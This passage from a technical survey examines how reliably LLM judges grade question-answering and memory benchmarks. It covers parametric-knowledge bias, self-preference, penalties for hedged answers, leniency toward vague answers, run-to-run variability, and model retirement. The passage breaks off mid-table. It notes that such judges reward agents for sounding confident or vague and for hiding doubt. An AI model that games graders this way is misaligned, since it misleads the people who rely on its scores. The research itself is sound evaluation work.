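The researchers attribute these failures to the judge's parametric knowledge. In their main control, they had each judge answer the questions itself. Where its answer disagreed with the original gold answer, they replaced the gold answer with the judge's. GPT-4o had 327 such cases on NQ-Open. The judges' accuracy was almost the same with the replacement as with the original, so changing the gold answer doesn't confuse a judge if the new one matches the judge's own.

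This control is imperfect. In these cases, the *original* gold answer conflicts with the judge's own, so if any conflict caused errors, the judge should have done worse with the original. The equal scores suggest that the conflicts were mild, perhaps because the judge had no firm answer or because the two answers differed only slightly. In one example, the original is "separationism" and GPT-4o's own answer is "secularism". A judge's own answers are also nearly always plausible, unlike randomly swapped ones.

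Three other results support the explanation. Replacing a person with someone famous caused more errors than replacing them with someone obscure. A model has stored plenty about Elizabeth II that rules her out as a goalkeeper, but little about a person it has barely encountered. Judges also followed the replaced gold answer more often when the question was about a fast-changing fact, on which their stored knowledge is probably weaker. Finally, the researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's written rationales from cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. All 50 appealed to outside facts to override the gold answer. The rationale about Mowgli, for instance, said that the correct answer should be Shere Khan. (The sample contained only failures, so it can't show how often reasoning has this effect.)

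GPT-4's apparent "overthinking" in Verga and colleagues' experiment would fit the same pattern.

### Prompt remedies and the claim of a fundamental limit

The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model still lost with each change when the gold answers were swapped.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
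|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Explicit instruction to use only the gold answer | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped gold answers | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several runs | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction helped in every column but did not fix most of the problem. Reasoning helped with plausible swaps but made grading much worse on random swaps in SciQ. With a loss of 66 points, GPT-4o was right at most 34% of the time, well below the 50% it would get by giving every answer the same verdict. It was largely grading against its own answer. With a prompt from Kamalloo and colleagues, the loss on SciQ was even larger, at 74.3 points.

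*Judging Against the Reference* calls the problem a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but that is hard to reconcile with its finding that GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any dataset. The paper is right that size alone doesn't help, since Qwen 2.5 72B lost 57.6 points on SciQ and the 7B version lost 42.3. But the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost only 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Both GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B were trained to reason at length before answering, which seems to help, whereas prompting GPT-4o to reason does not. This training isn't enough in a small model, since the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B still lost 40.0 points.

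This seems to have been a serious weakness of the judges most people used in 2024 and early 2025, and one that training can mostly remove. After random swaps, though, GPT-5 still accepted 7% to 8% of the candidates that gave the original answer on three of the four datasets.

On an ordinary benchmark, most gold answers are right and don't conflict with the judge's stored knowledge. Conflicts arise when the gold answer is wrong, when the benchmark is deliberately counterfactual, or when a fact has changed since the judge's training. Suppose an office changed hands last month after twenty years, and the gold answer is the new holder. An agent that searches the web finds the new name, which a judge like GPT-4o may reject. An agent that answers from memory gives the old name, which a judge like the small Qwen3 model may accept. Both errors favour the agent that shares the judge's stored knowledge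 over the one that looked the answer up.

### When there is no gold answer

Without a gold answer, the judge has to rely on what it knows or can work out. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark. Six models produced 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, marking it wrong if it contained any mistake, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

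In one test, judges had to pick the correct one of two responses. GPT-4o first wrote its own answer to use in place of a gold answer. Its agreement with the human graders was much higher on questions it could answer correctly (kappa 0.86) than on those it couldn't (0.16). Judges given no reference answer showed the same pattern. Reference answers written by the experts largely fixed the problem, and a small model such as Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with them than GPT-4o did without them.

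Krumdick and colleagues also compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Belonging to a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert answer edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The last row helps interpret the swapped-reference experiment. Kappa should have stayed near 0.46 if judges had ignored the wrong references, and fallen to about zero or lower if they had relied on them entirely, because they would then have rejected every correct response. The actual value lies between the two, which suggests that both the reference and the judge's own knowledge affect its verdicts.

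Gold answers can contain errors when a strong model is used to write the missing ones. GPT-4 wrote them for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Judging without a gold answer can raise or lower the overall score, but it tends to underrate the best agents, which stand out by solving questions that others can't. If the judge can't solve those questions either, it may reject the right answer and accept a wrong one that matches its own.

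Source passages only partly substitute for a reference answer. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a student-support chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, using the passages the chatbot had retrieved. It agreed fairly well with human graders about whether the answers were grounded in those passages, with an average score of 1.67 to their 1.63. It was more generous on correctness, averaging 1.44 to their 1.24, and its agreement with them was low (kappa 0.14). An answer can follow a passage and still be wrong, for example because the passage covers a different case.

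Judges also become less stable when comparing the general quality of two responses. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges pairs of responses in both orders. When the responses all came from one model and so were close in quality, even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. People were inconsistent in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks. The tasks included open-ended requests as well as factual questions, so these figures don't apply to a judge that compares a short answer with a gold one.

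### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is the tendency of a judge model to rate its own output above other models' output. The judge's output may really be better, so a higher score alone doesn't prove bias. For example, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly and grades without error will score itself 20 percentage points above a rival that answers 60% correctly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises much of the earlier work for failing to separate bias from real differences in quality.

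Researchers need some independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that a judge's response style and training data both affect the bias. But those three models have their own biases. For questions with definite answers, researchers can use the correct answers instead.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, did this with mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven models each compared their own response with responses from seven other models, without seeing the gold answer. Consider only the pairs in which exactly one response is right. Let *a* be the number of pairs in which the judge prefers its own response and is right to do so, *b* the number in which it prefers its own response but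 the other is right, and *w* the total number in which its own response is wrong. Then

$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{harmful rate} = \frac{b}{w}$$

(The published figures average these over the seven opponents.)

A judge can have a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate at once. Suppose its own response is the right one in 80 of 100 pairs and the wrong one in 20, and it picks its own response in 78 of the 80 and 15 of the 20. The legitimate share is 78/93, or 84%, so when it picks its own response, that response is usually right. The harmful rate is 15/20, or 75%, so when its own response is wrong, it usually picks it anyway.

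The real results are similar. On the mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 72B had a legitimate share of 97% but a harmful rate of 86%. Its harmful rate on the knowledge questions was 73%. Stronger models generally had higher harmful rates, though the rate applied to fewer cases because they made fewer mistakes. Writing out reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate, and models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates.

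Even the harmful rate may not measure favouritism. A model that gets a problem wrong will often get it wrong again when judging, and would then prefer the same wrong answer from any model. To isolate a preference for its own output, researchers would have to compare it with a second judge that makes the same mistake, or have it grade the same wrong answer in another model's words. The distinction hardly matters for an evaluation, since an agent built on the judge's model gets too much credit either way.

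Giving the judge a gold answer seems to remove most of its preference for its own model's answers. Any remaining preference shows up as a difference between the judge's error rates on its own model and on other models. If the judge scores its own model 4 points higher than people do, and other models 1 point higher, the bias is 3 points. Ho and colleagues looked for this bias in their open-model judges and found no sign that a judge favoured its own answers or those of other models from the same family. Their human-graded sample was small, though, so they could have missed a bias of a few points.

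The bias is unlikely to be exactly zero, because a judge's own wrong answer is by definition one that its stored knowledge supports, and the swapped-reference experiment shows that judges sometimes accept such answers even when they contradict the gold answer. Using a judge from a different company than the agents' models is an easy precaution, but it doesn't help with misconceptions that models share.

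### Length and expressions of uncertainty

Later judges have much less trouble with long answers than the GPT-3.5 judge had with Bing Chat's in Wang and colleagues' 2023 study. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reused 2,000 human-graded answers from that study, half from GPT-4 and half from Bing Chat. With the original wording, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers and 88.9% of Bing Chat's. Llama 3 70B accepted 94.8% and 94.6%, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of Bing Chat's correct answers than of GPT-4's. In these results, any remaining length penalty lowers reported accuracy and favours agents that answer briefly by a few points at most.

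Expressions of uncertainty had a much larger effect. The researchers made two more versions of each answer without changing the facts, one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges saw the question, the gold answers and one version of the answer.

People marked 84.4% of GPT-4's 1,000 answers as correct. The published error rates imply the following judge accuracy, in percent, for the three versions.

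| Judge | Unchanged | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81 | 80 | 64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74 | 74 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72 | 67 | 67 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85 | 84 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88 | 82 | 42 |

With GPT-4o as the judge, an agent that hedged every answer would score 17 points lower on accuracy without getting any more questions wrong. Hedging cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct answers from 92.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4o also rejected slightly more of the wrong answers, but only because it rejected more answers overall. GPT-4 Turbo, the older model, barely changed, so it was the more reliable judge here. On Bing Chat's longer replies, hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers by only 6.6 points, possibly because a single hedge matters less in a longer text.

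Making answers sound confident or hedged didn't affect human graders. Nine people, three for each version, graded a sample of 100 answers. They agreed with the original labels 87.3% of the time for unchanged and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

When a judge has no gold answer, hedging can reverse its ranking of two models. Llama 3 70B compared responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to various instructions and preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses only, the rate fell to 22.8%. Preferring a confident response isn't always an error when the task is to pick the better of two, but a few words should cause far less than a 36-point drop.

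This bias lowers reported accuracy and favours agents that sound confident, whether or not their confidence is justified. That is a problem when the grader is used to train agents, because it rewards them for hiding doubt. In the 2024 study, better prompts reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Partly right answers

LLM judges are better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than at recognising incomplete ones. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) had a person and several language models grade the same 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the person on 83.9% of answers when "incomplete" and "correct" counted as a match, but on only 68.7% when they didn't. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement fell from about 84% to 54%.

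LLM judges can be too lenient or too strict. In Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo was usually too lenient with vague or incomplete answers. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions with official answers, was too strict. People marked 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers correct, but the judge marked only 62.1% correct. It rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the official answer but less specific, and the human graders had accepted them.

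A lenient judge raises reported accuracy and favours agents that give vague or partial answers, while a strict judge lowers it and favours agents that spell everything out.

Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues (2026) classified such errors in more detail in *RUMBA*. Their benchmark, written in Russian and translated into English, has 1,543 questions that test whether an assistant remembers facts from long conversations. The judge compares each answer with a gold answer and grades it as wrong, incomplete, correct, or correct with extra details that the gold answer doesn't support. The last two grades count towards accuracy.

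The Russian judge was POLLUX, a model trained for grading, and the English judge was DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model. A linguist examined the 77 cases where POLLUX's grade differed from the human grade and the 96 where DeepSeek-R1's did. These cases are grouped below by their effect on the score.

| Judge's error | POLLUX | DeepSeek-R1 | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer graded incomplete or wrong | 21 | 10 | lowers it |
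| Correct answer with extra details graded incomplete or wrong | 16 | 1 | lowers it |
| Wrong answer graded correct, with or without extra details | 21 | 32 | raises it |
| Incomplete answer graded correct, with or without extra details | 0 | 4 | raises it |
| Wrong answer graded incomplete | 9 | 30 | none |
| Confusion between the two correct grades | 10 | 19 | none |

POLLUX was too strict in 37 of its 58 errors that affected the score, and DeepSeek-R1 was too lenient in 36 of its 47. Agents that add detail accounted for 16 of POLLUX's 37 false rejections. But 19 of its 21 false acceptances were wrong answers that it graded as correct with extra details, a fourth grade meant to protect wordy but correct answers.

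Both judges' most common mistake was misjudging whether an answer preserved the main point of the gold answer. This accounted for 87 of DeepSeek-R1's 96 errors and 50 of POLLUX's 77. In another 21 cases, POLLUX wrote a mostly sensible rationale and then gave a grade that contradicted it.

These error rates are low, at 5.0% and 6.2% of the questions, and errors in the two directions partly cancel out. On net, they would lower Russian accuracy by about 1.0 point and raise English accuracy by about 1.6. The combined 2.7 points is almost as large as the gap the benchmark reports for GPT-4.1 mini given the full conversations, which scored 60.1% in Russian and 62.9% in English. Shevtsova and colleagues warn that part of the difference between the languages may come from the judges.

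## Does a judge give the same verdict when the run, prompt or model changes?

A judge often gives the same verdict, but not always. Repeating a run changes some individual verdicts but usually moves a system's overall score only slightly. Score changes from switching the judge model have ranged from under one point to 16 points, and changing the prompt can reverse the verdict on a whole class of answers. These differences matter because researchers often compare a new score with one that others published using a different prompt and judge.

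### Repeated runs

A judge may not be repeatable even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token, because the probabilities themselves can vary slightly between runs. Computers round the result of every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the number format that most programs use, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A language model adds up huge quantities of numbers for every token, usually with much coarser rounding. Companies that host models also process many customers' requests together, and the size of each batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order in which the hardware adds the numbers.

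These tiny differences don't matter if the judge gives "correct" a probability of 99%, but they can reverse the verdict if "correct" and "incorrect" are almost tied. A judge that writes a rationale first has more chances to diverge, since one different word early in the rationale can lead to a different argument. A research group that runs an open model on its own machines can prevent this by keeping the software, hardware and batches the same. Customers of a commercial model can't control these, and some reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting.

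Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. The tasks included SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source article, and MT-Bench, where it decides which of two chatbot conversations is better or declares a tie.

They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For SummaC, they also compared the verdicts with human labels, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

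| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Balanced accuracy, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 ± 2.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 ± 0.5 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

With two possible labels, chance disagreement is at most about 50%, so the SummaC alphas mean that two runs disagreed on at most 34% of the summaries for Llama, 19% for DeepSeek-R1 and 11% for Qwen3. On MT-Bench, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the comparisons.

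Balanced accuracy varied much less than the individual verdicts. Its standard deviation between runs was only 0.3 points for Qwen3, because most changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. Researchers can therefore use a fairly inconsistent judge to measure how well a system did overall, but not to study individual failures.

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes a judge repeatable but less accurate. The table only weakly supports the claim about accuracy. Without sampling, balanced accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points below the average single run, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. The majority vote was clearly better than both, and beat a single run by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

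Comparing a short answer with a gold one should be easier to do consistently than either of these tasks. "British pounds" either matches "pound sterling" or it doesn't, whereas two chatbot conversations may be about equally good. For multi-hop benchmarks, the inconsistent verdicts probably occur mostly in boundary cases like those Haas and colleagues found by grading each SimpleQA response ten times.

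### What averaging removes

Suppose a judge grades *n* answers, and let *p*ᵢ be the probability that it marks answer *i* correct in any one run. If the verdicts vary independently, the score averaged over *k* runs has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{k}}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are borderline, each with a probability *p*ᵢ of 0.5 of being marked correct, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the rest. The standard deviation of the measured accuracy is then 0.5 percentage points for a single run and 0.25 for the average of four. Averaging enough runs almost eliminates this random error.

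Suppose the judge also accepts 40 wrong answers in every run because its prompt is too lenient. These answers have a *p*ᵢ of 1, so they add nothing to the standard deviation, but they make the score four points too high. Averaging a hundred runs doesn't remove this error. Repeated runs measure only how much a judge's score varies around its typical value, so they can't show how far that value is from the true score.

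Unlike averaging the scores, majority voting over runs moves each verdict closer to the one the judge gives most often. If the judge gives the right verdict on an answer 70% of the time, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time, but if the judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right only 22% of the time. Voting improved the results on SummaC because the more frequent verdict was right for most of the summaries on which the runs differed. When a judge usually rejects a correct answer because of its parametric knowledge, voting makes the error more consistent.

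### Different prompts on LoCoMo

Researchers have given judges different instructions for grading the same questions from the LoCoMo benchmark. The benchmark tests whether an AI system can remember long conversations, and its usual form has ten conversations and 1,540 questions. Some are multi-hop questions, which draw on different parts of a conversation. For example, the gold answer to one question is a mansion and a Ferrari, so a system that finds only the Ferrari has given half the answer.

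According to *Synthius-Mem* (2026), the original LoCoMo paper scored answers with token F1, but developers of memory systems have since moved to LLM judges without agreeing on the instructions. Mem0's developers tell their judge to be generous, another team uses a five-point scale, and a third has never published its prompt.

Other studies also use Mem0's prompt. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) follows Mem0's protocol with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, use a version of the prompt at a temperature of zero. The prompt tells the judge to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer", and to accept relative dates such as "last Tuesday" if they refer to the right day.

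The rule about dates only allows for different wording, but the rule about topics changes what counts as correct. Read literally, it would accept "a Ferrari" when the gold answer is the mansion and the Ferrari, and perhaps even "some expensive things". *Synthius-Mem*, arguing against token F1, gives the example of a question about what setback Melanie faced in October 2023. The gold answer is that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery, and the system answered that she was in a serious car accident on a family trip to the Grand Canyon. *Synthius-Mem* considers this correct, saying that both describe the same injury. But the system's answer mentions neither an injury nor pottery, so a judge using the SimpleQA rules would probably reject it.

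**One audit found that the judge was strict.** The most thorough audit of LoCoMo grading, in *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found almost no false acceptances, even though the judge's prompt was generous. The audit covered 3,768 verdicts, from 12 methods tested on 314 of the questions. Three people reviewed every verdict and, by majority vote, overturned 293 false rejections and one false acceptance. The published scores imply that the judge had rejected about 12% of the correct answers and accepted one of nearly 1,300 wrong ones.

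The judge was DeepSeek-V4-Pro at a temperature of zero. Yu and colleagues used what they call the official LoCoMo script and prompt, without changes, but they don't reproduce the prompt. The original LoCoMo paper used token F1, so it's unclear whether their prompt was the generous one, though the judge's errors suggest it wasn't. The judge treated "3" and "3 weddings" as different answers, failed to match relative dates such as "last week" with the gold date, and ignored correct answers that came with a remark such as "no exact date is given". The generous prompt explicitly covers relative dates, and its topic rule should have covered the weddings answer.

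The errors also affected some systems more than others. Here are six of the 12 methods, with scores in percent.

| Method | Score from the judge | Score after correction | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| LazyMem with Qwen3 32B | 69 | 75 | 18 |
| NanoMemory | 68 | 72 | 13 |
| Simple retrieval of 20 messages | 67 | 74 | 20 |
| Simple retrieval of 50 messages | 66 | 74 | 25 |
| LightMem | 47 | 58 | 36 |
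| Mem0 | 45 | 56 | 35 |

The judge rejected about 20% of the correct answers from LightMem and Mem0 but only about 6% of those from NanoMemory. Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe the bias as consistent across methods, because every method's score was too low. NanoMemory scored slightly higher than both simple retrieval methods before the correction but lower than both afterwards.

The reviewers saw the judge's verdict while checking it, which may have made them less willing to overrule it. Still, with the same procedure on a second benchmark, LongMemEval, they changed 34 of 1,300 verdicts, correcting 18 false rejections and 16 false acceptances. The same model judged both benchmarks, so its one-sided errors on LoCoMo must have come partly from the prompt, the questions or the gold answers.

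**Audits that found lenient judges.** For *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs generated a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions and had gpt-4o-mini grade them with the settings and prompts that published evaluations had used. The judge accepted 62.8% of the answers that were on the right topic but missed every specific detail. It caught about 89% of the answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date.

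How much a real system's score rises when the judge accepts wrong answers depends on the kind of wrong answers the system gives. Suppose it answers 60% of the questions correctly. If all its wrong answers contain specific errors, the judge accepts about 11% of them, and the score rises by about 4 points. If they are all vague, the judge accepts about 63%, and the score rises by about 25 points. An agent that answers vaguely because it found the right conversation but not the fact would therefore gain far more than one that confidently gives the wrong date.

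*MemLens* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory for models that process both images and text, also found its judge too lenient, though by much less. It used fixed rules to regrade 12,234 answers that were simple enough for a program to check. The judge's leniency had raised accuracy by about 5 points but had not changed the order of the top systems.

The two LoCoMo audits don't contradict each other. Penfield Labs tested only wrong answers, so its audit couldn't find false rejections, and real systems might never give most of those answers. It also used a different judge from Yu and colleagues, and possibly a different prompt. A judge could easily accept vague answers and still reject "last week" when it refers to the correct date.

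Scores from different LoCoMo studies are therefore hard to compare. *ERSkill* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini with the generous prompt as its judge. With one answering model, the systems LightMem and MemSkill scored 65% and 60%. In the LazyMem study, which apparently used the same number of questions, they scored 47% and 43%. Human correction raised these figures to 58% and 50%, so judge error could explain a good part of the gap between the studies. The rest could come from false acceptances in *ERSkill* or from the different models that wrote the answers.

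Isolating the effect of the prompt would require regrading the same LoCoMo answers with the same judge under both prompts. Verga and colleagues did this kind of test on Natural Questions, where GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.73 depending on the prompt.

### Different judge models

Changing only the judge model sometimes has almost no effect. *EvalMem* (2026) compared seven memory systems on LoCoMo with gpt-5-mini as the judge, then regraded the same answers with gpt-4o. No system's score changed by more than 0.6 points, and the ranking stayed the same. MemoryOS, which tends to write longer answers, had the largest change. In a separate check against human graders, the few disagreements involved long answers that mixed the right value with outdated details, hedged guesses and dates in unusual forms.

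The effect can be much larger with other judges. In the 2024 study of expressions of uncertainty, five judges' scores for the same GPT-4 answers in their original wording ranged from 72% to 88%. Switching the judge from GPT-4 Turbo to the newer GPT-4o would have raised the score by seven points with no change to the system being graded.

Two judges can give similar overall scores while disagreeing on individual answers, because their disagreements may cancel out. They can also agree on an answer and both be wrong. Suppose two judges each misgrade 10% of the answers but agree with each other on 95%. On the 5% where they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so each judge is wrong alone on 2.5% of the answers. Both are wrong on another 7.5%, and adding a third judge and taking a majority vote can't fix those errors, even if the third judge is always right.

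A vote between different models can therefore correct more errors than a vote between runs of one model, but only where the models err on different answers. For example, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B could outvote GPT-4o when it rejects a correct answer for sounding unsure. This is also why the mixed panel of Verga and colleagues did well. But if all the judges receive a wrong gold answer, share a misconception or follow the rule about touching on the same topic, they will tend to make the same error, and the researcher has to change the gold answer or the prompt.

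### When a judge is retired

Researchers can't keep a commercial model indefinitely, as they can a prompt. OpenAI regularly shuts down old versions, and has already shut down most versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The table combines the dates on OpenAI's *Deprecations* page in mid-2026 with those that OpenAI had announced by November.

| Version | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 (the first GPT-4) | 26 March 2026 |
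| gpt-4-0125-preview (GPT-4 Turbo preview) | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 (the first GPT-4o) | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | 14 January 2027 |

In early December 2026, researchers can therefore still use two versions of GPT-4o and one of GPT-4o mini, but no version of the original GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Nobody can rerun the GPT-4 judge from the 2023 study of NQ-Open through OpenAI's standard interface. From mid-January, the same will be true of the gpt-4o-mini judge that Chen and colleagues used for their multi-hop agent, and of the GPT-4o grader in OpenAI's version of SimpleQA. (OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.)

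Newer judge models are not necessarily available for longer. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini shut down on 11 December 2026, about three months after *EvalMem* appeared with GPT-5 mini as its main judge. Its backup judge, GPT-4o, shuts down a month later, in January. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns three months ahead, although it promises on the same page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models.

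It can also be hard to tell which model version an old study used. Short names such as "gpt-4o" are aliases that OpenAI can point to a different dated version. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user lists "gpt-4o" as pointing to the August 2024 version. The first GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so a paper from late 2024 that names only "GPT-4o" could have used either.

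Once a judge model is no longer available, nobody can reproduce its old scores exactly or grade a new system the same way. Suppose a 2024 paper reports 74% for an agent with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and a new agent gets 80% with GPT-4o. Those two judges differed by seven points on the GPT-4 answers in the uncertainty study, so the new agent may be no better than the old one. Subtracting seven points from the new score wouldn't fix this, because the difference between two judges depends on how each agent words its answers.

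If the old agent's answers are public, researchers can grade both agents with the same new judge. The absolute scores may change, but the comparison is fair as long as the new judge treats both agents' answers alike. If only a percentage is public, researchers have to run the old agent again, which may be impossible if it was built on a retired model. While both judges are still available, researchers can follow OpenAI's advice to customers, which is to send the same requests to the old and new models and compare the results before switching.

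Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. A researcher who saves the weights, the prompt and the software can use the same judge years later, though rounding may change an occasional verdict. One open model, Llama 3 70B, agreed with people about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did in Thakur and colleagues' tests on TriviaQA.

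## What if the gold answer is incomplete, outdated or wrong?

A grader can check whether a candidate answer agrees with the gold answer or whether it is factually correct. The two checks give the same verdict only if the gold answer is right, complete and up to date. For the question "What is the largest city in Ohio?", one benchmark's gold list names Cleveland, which used to be the largest. A system answered Columbus, which is the largest now, and an LLM judge tested by Feng and colleagues rejected this correct answer, which did not match the gold list.

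Studies of judge accuracy measure either agreement with the gold answer or factual correctness, often without stating which. Wang and colleagues told their human graders to follow the gold answer even if it was factually wrong, while Kamalloo and colleagues' graders could look up the facts and accept answers missing from the gold list. A judge that always follows the gold answer would therefore seem more accurate in the first study than in the second.

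*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025), an audit of benchmarks built on databases of facts, distinguishes three kinds of fault in gold answers. A gold answer can be wrong from the start, as when the stored answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005. It can be outdated, which is common for questions about political offices. Or it can be incomplete, listing only some of the valid answers. An incomplete gold answer only leads the grader to reject correct answers, while a wrong or outdated one also leads it to accept incorrect answers that match it.

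### Grading against the facts

Feng and colleagues measured how much the two targets differ. They took 998 answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA from EVOUNA, Wang and colleagues' collection of graded answers. They sampled nearly equal numbers from every combination of dataset, answering system and EVOUNA label, so about half of the answers had been labeled incorrect.

Two annotators then labelled 400 of the answers. They saw only the question and the answer, looked up the facts themselves and did not use language models. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.74, and a third person settled the 44 disagreements. The final labels were 272 correct, 112 incorrect, and 16 that were refusals or impossible to decide.

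The 400 included all 167 answers on which the verdict of the researchers' new grader, FactForm, differed from that of at least one of three simpler LLM judges. The other 233 were a random sample of the remaining 831, and the researchers gave them more weight so that the results represented all 998. By this estimate, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, and about 4% of those marked correct are factually wrong.

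The next table compares FactForm with eight existing graders on the 384 answers labelled correct or incorrect. The lenient error is the average score a grader gives to incorrect answers, and the strict error is 1 minus its average score for correct answers. For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are its rates of false acceptance and false rejection. The balanced error is the average of the lenient and strict errors.

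| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 |
| Containment match | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| LLM judge, binary | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
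| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

The binary judge accepted very few wrong answers but rejected about a fifth of the correct ones, partly because it was given only the gold list as a reference and was told to give no credit for partly correct answers. In earlier tests on 624 answers, binary judging against the gold list wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, most of them where the list was incomplete.

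### How FactForm works

FactForm accepts an answer that matches the gold list and otherwise looks for independent evidence. It has three steps:

1. A language model sees only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia search queries. A program keeps about 4,000 characters of the passages it finds, and a second call to the model condenses them into a note of at most six sentences. If the passages don't settle the question, the note states that instead.
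2. The judge receives the question, the gold list, the note and the candidate answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. It records whether the candidate commits to one answer and how that answer relates to the gold list. If there is no match, it records whether the note supports or contradicts the answer. It uses its own knowledge only if the answer differs from the gold list and the note doesn't settle the matter. It also checks for a false statement about the very thing the question asks, and estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.
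3. A program converts the completed form into a score.

Leaving the candidate answer out of the search keeps a wrong answer from biasing the results towards passages that seem to support it. It also lets the same note be used for every system's answer to the question.

The table below gives the score for each outcome, how often FactForm reached it on the labelled answers (weighted to represent all 998), and how often people judged those answers correct.

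| Outcome on the form | Score | Share of answers | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
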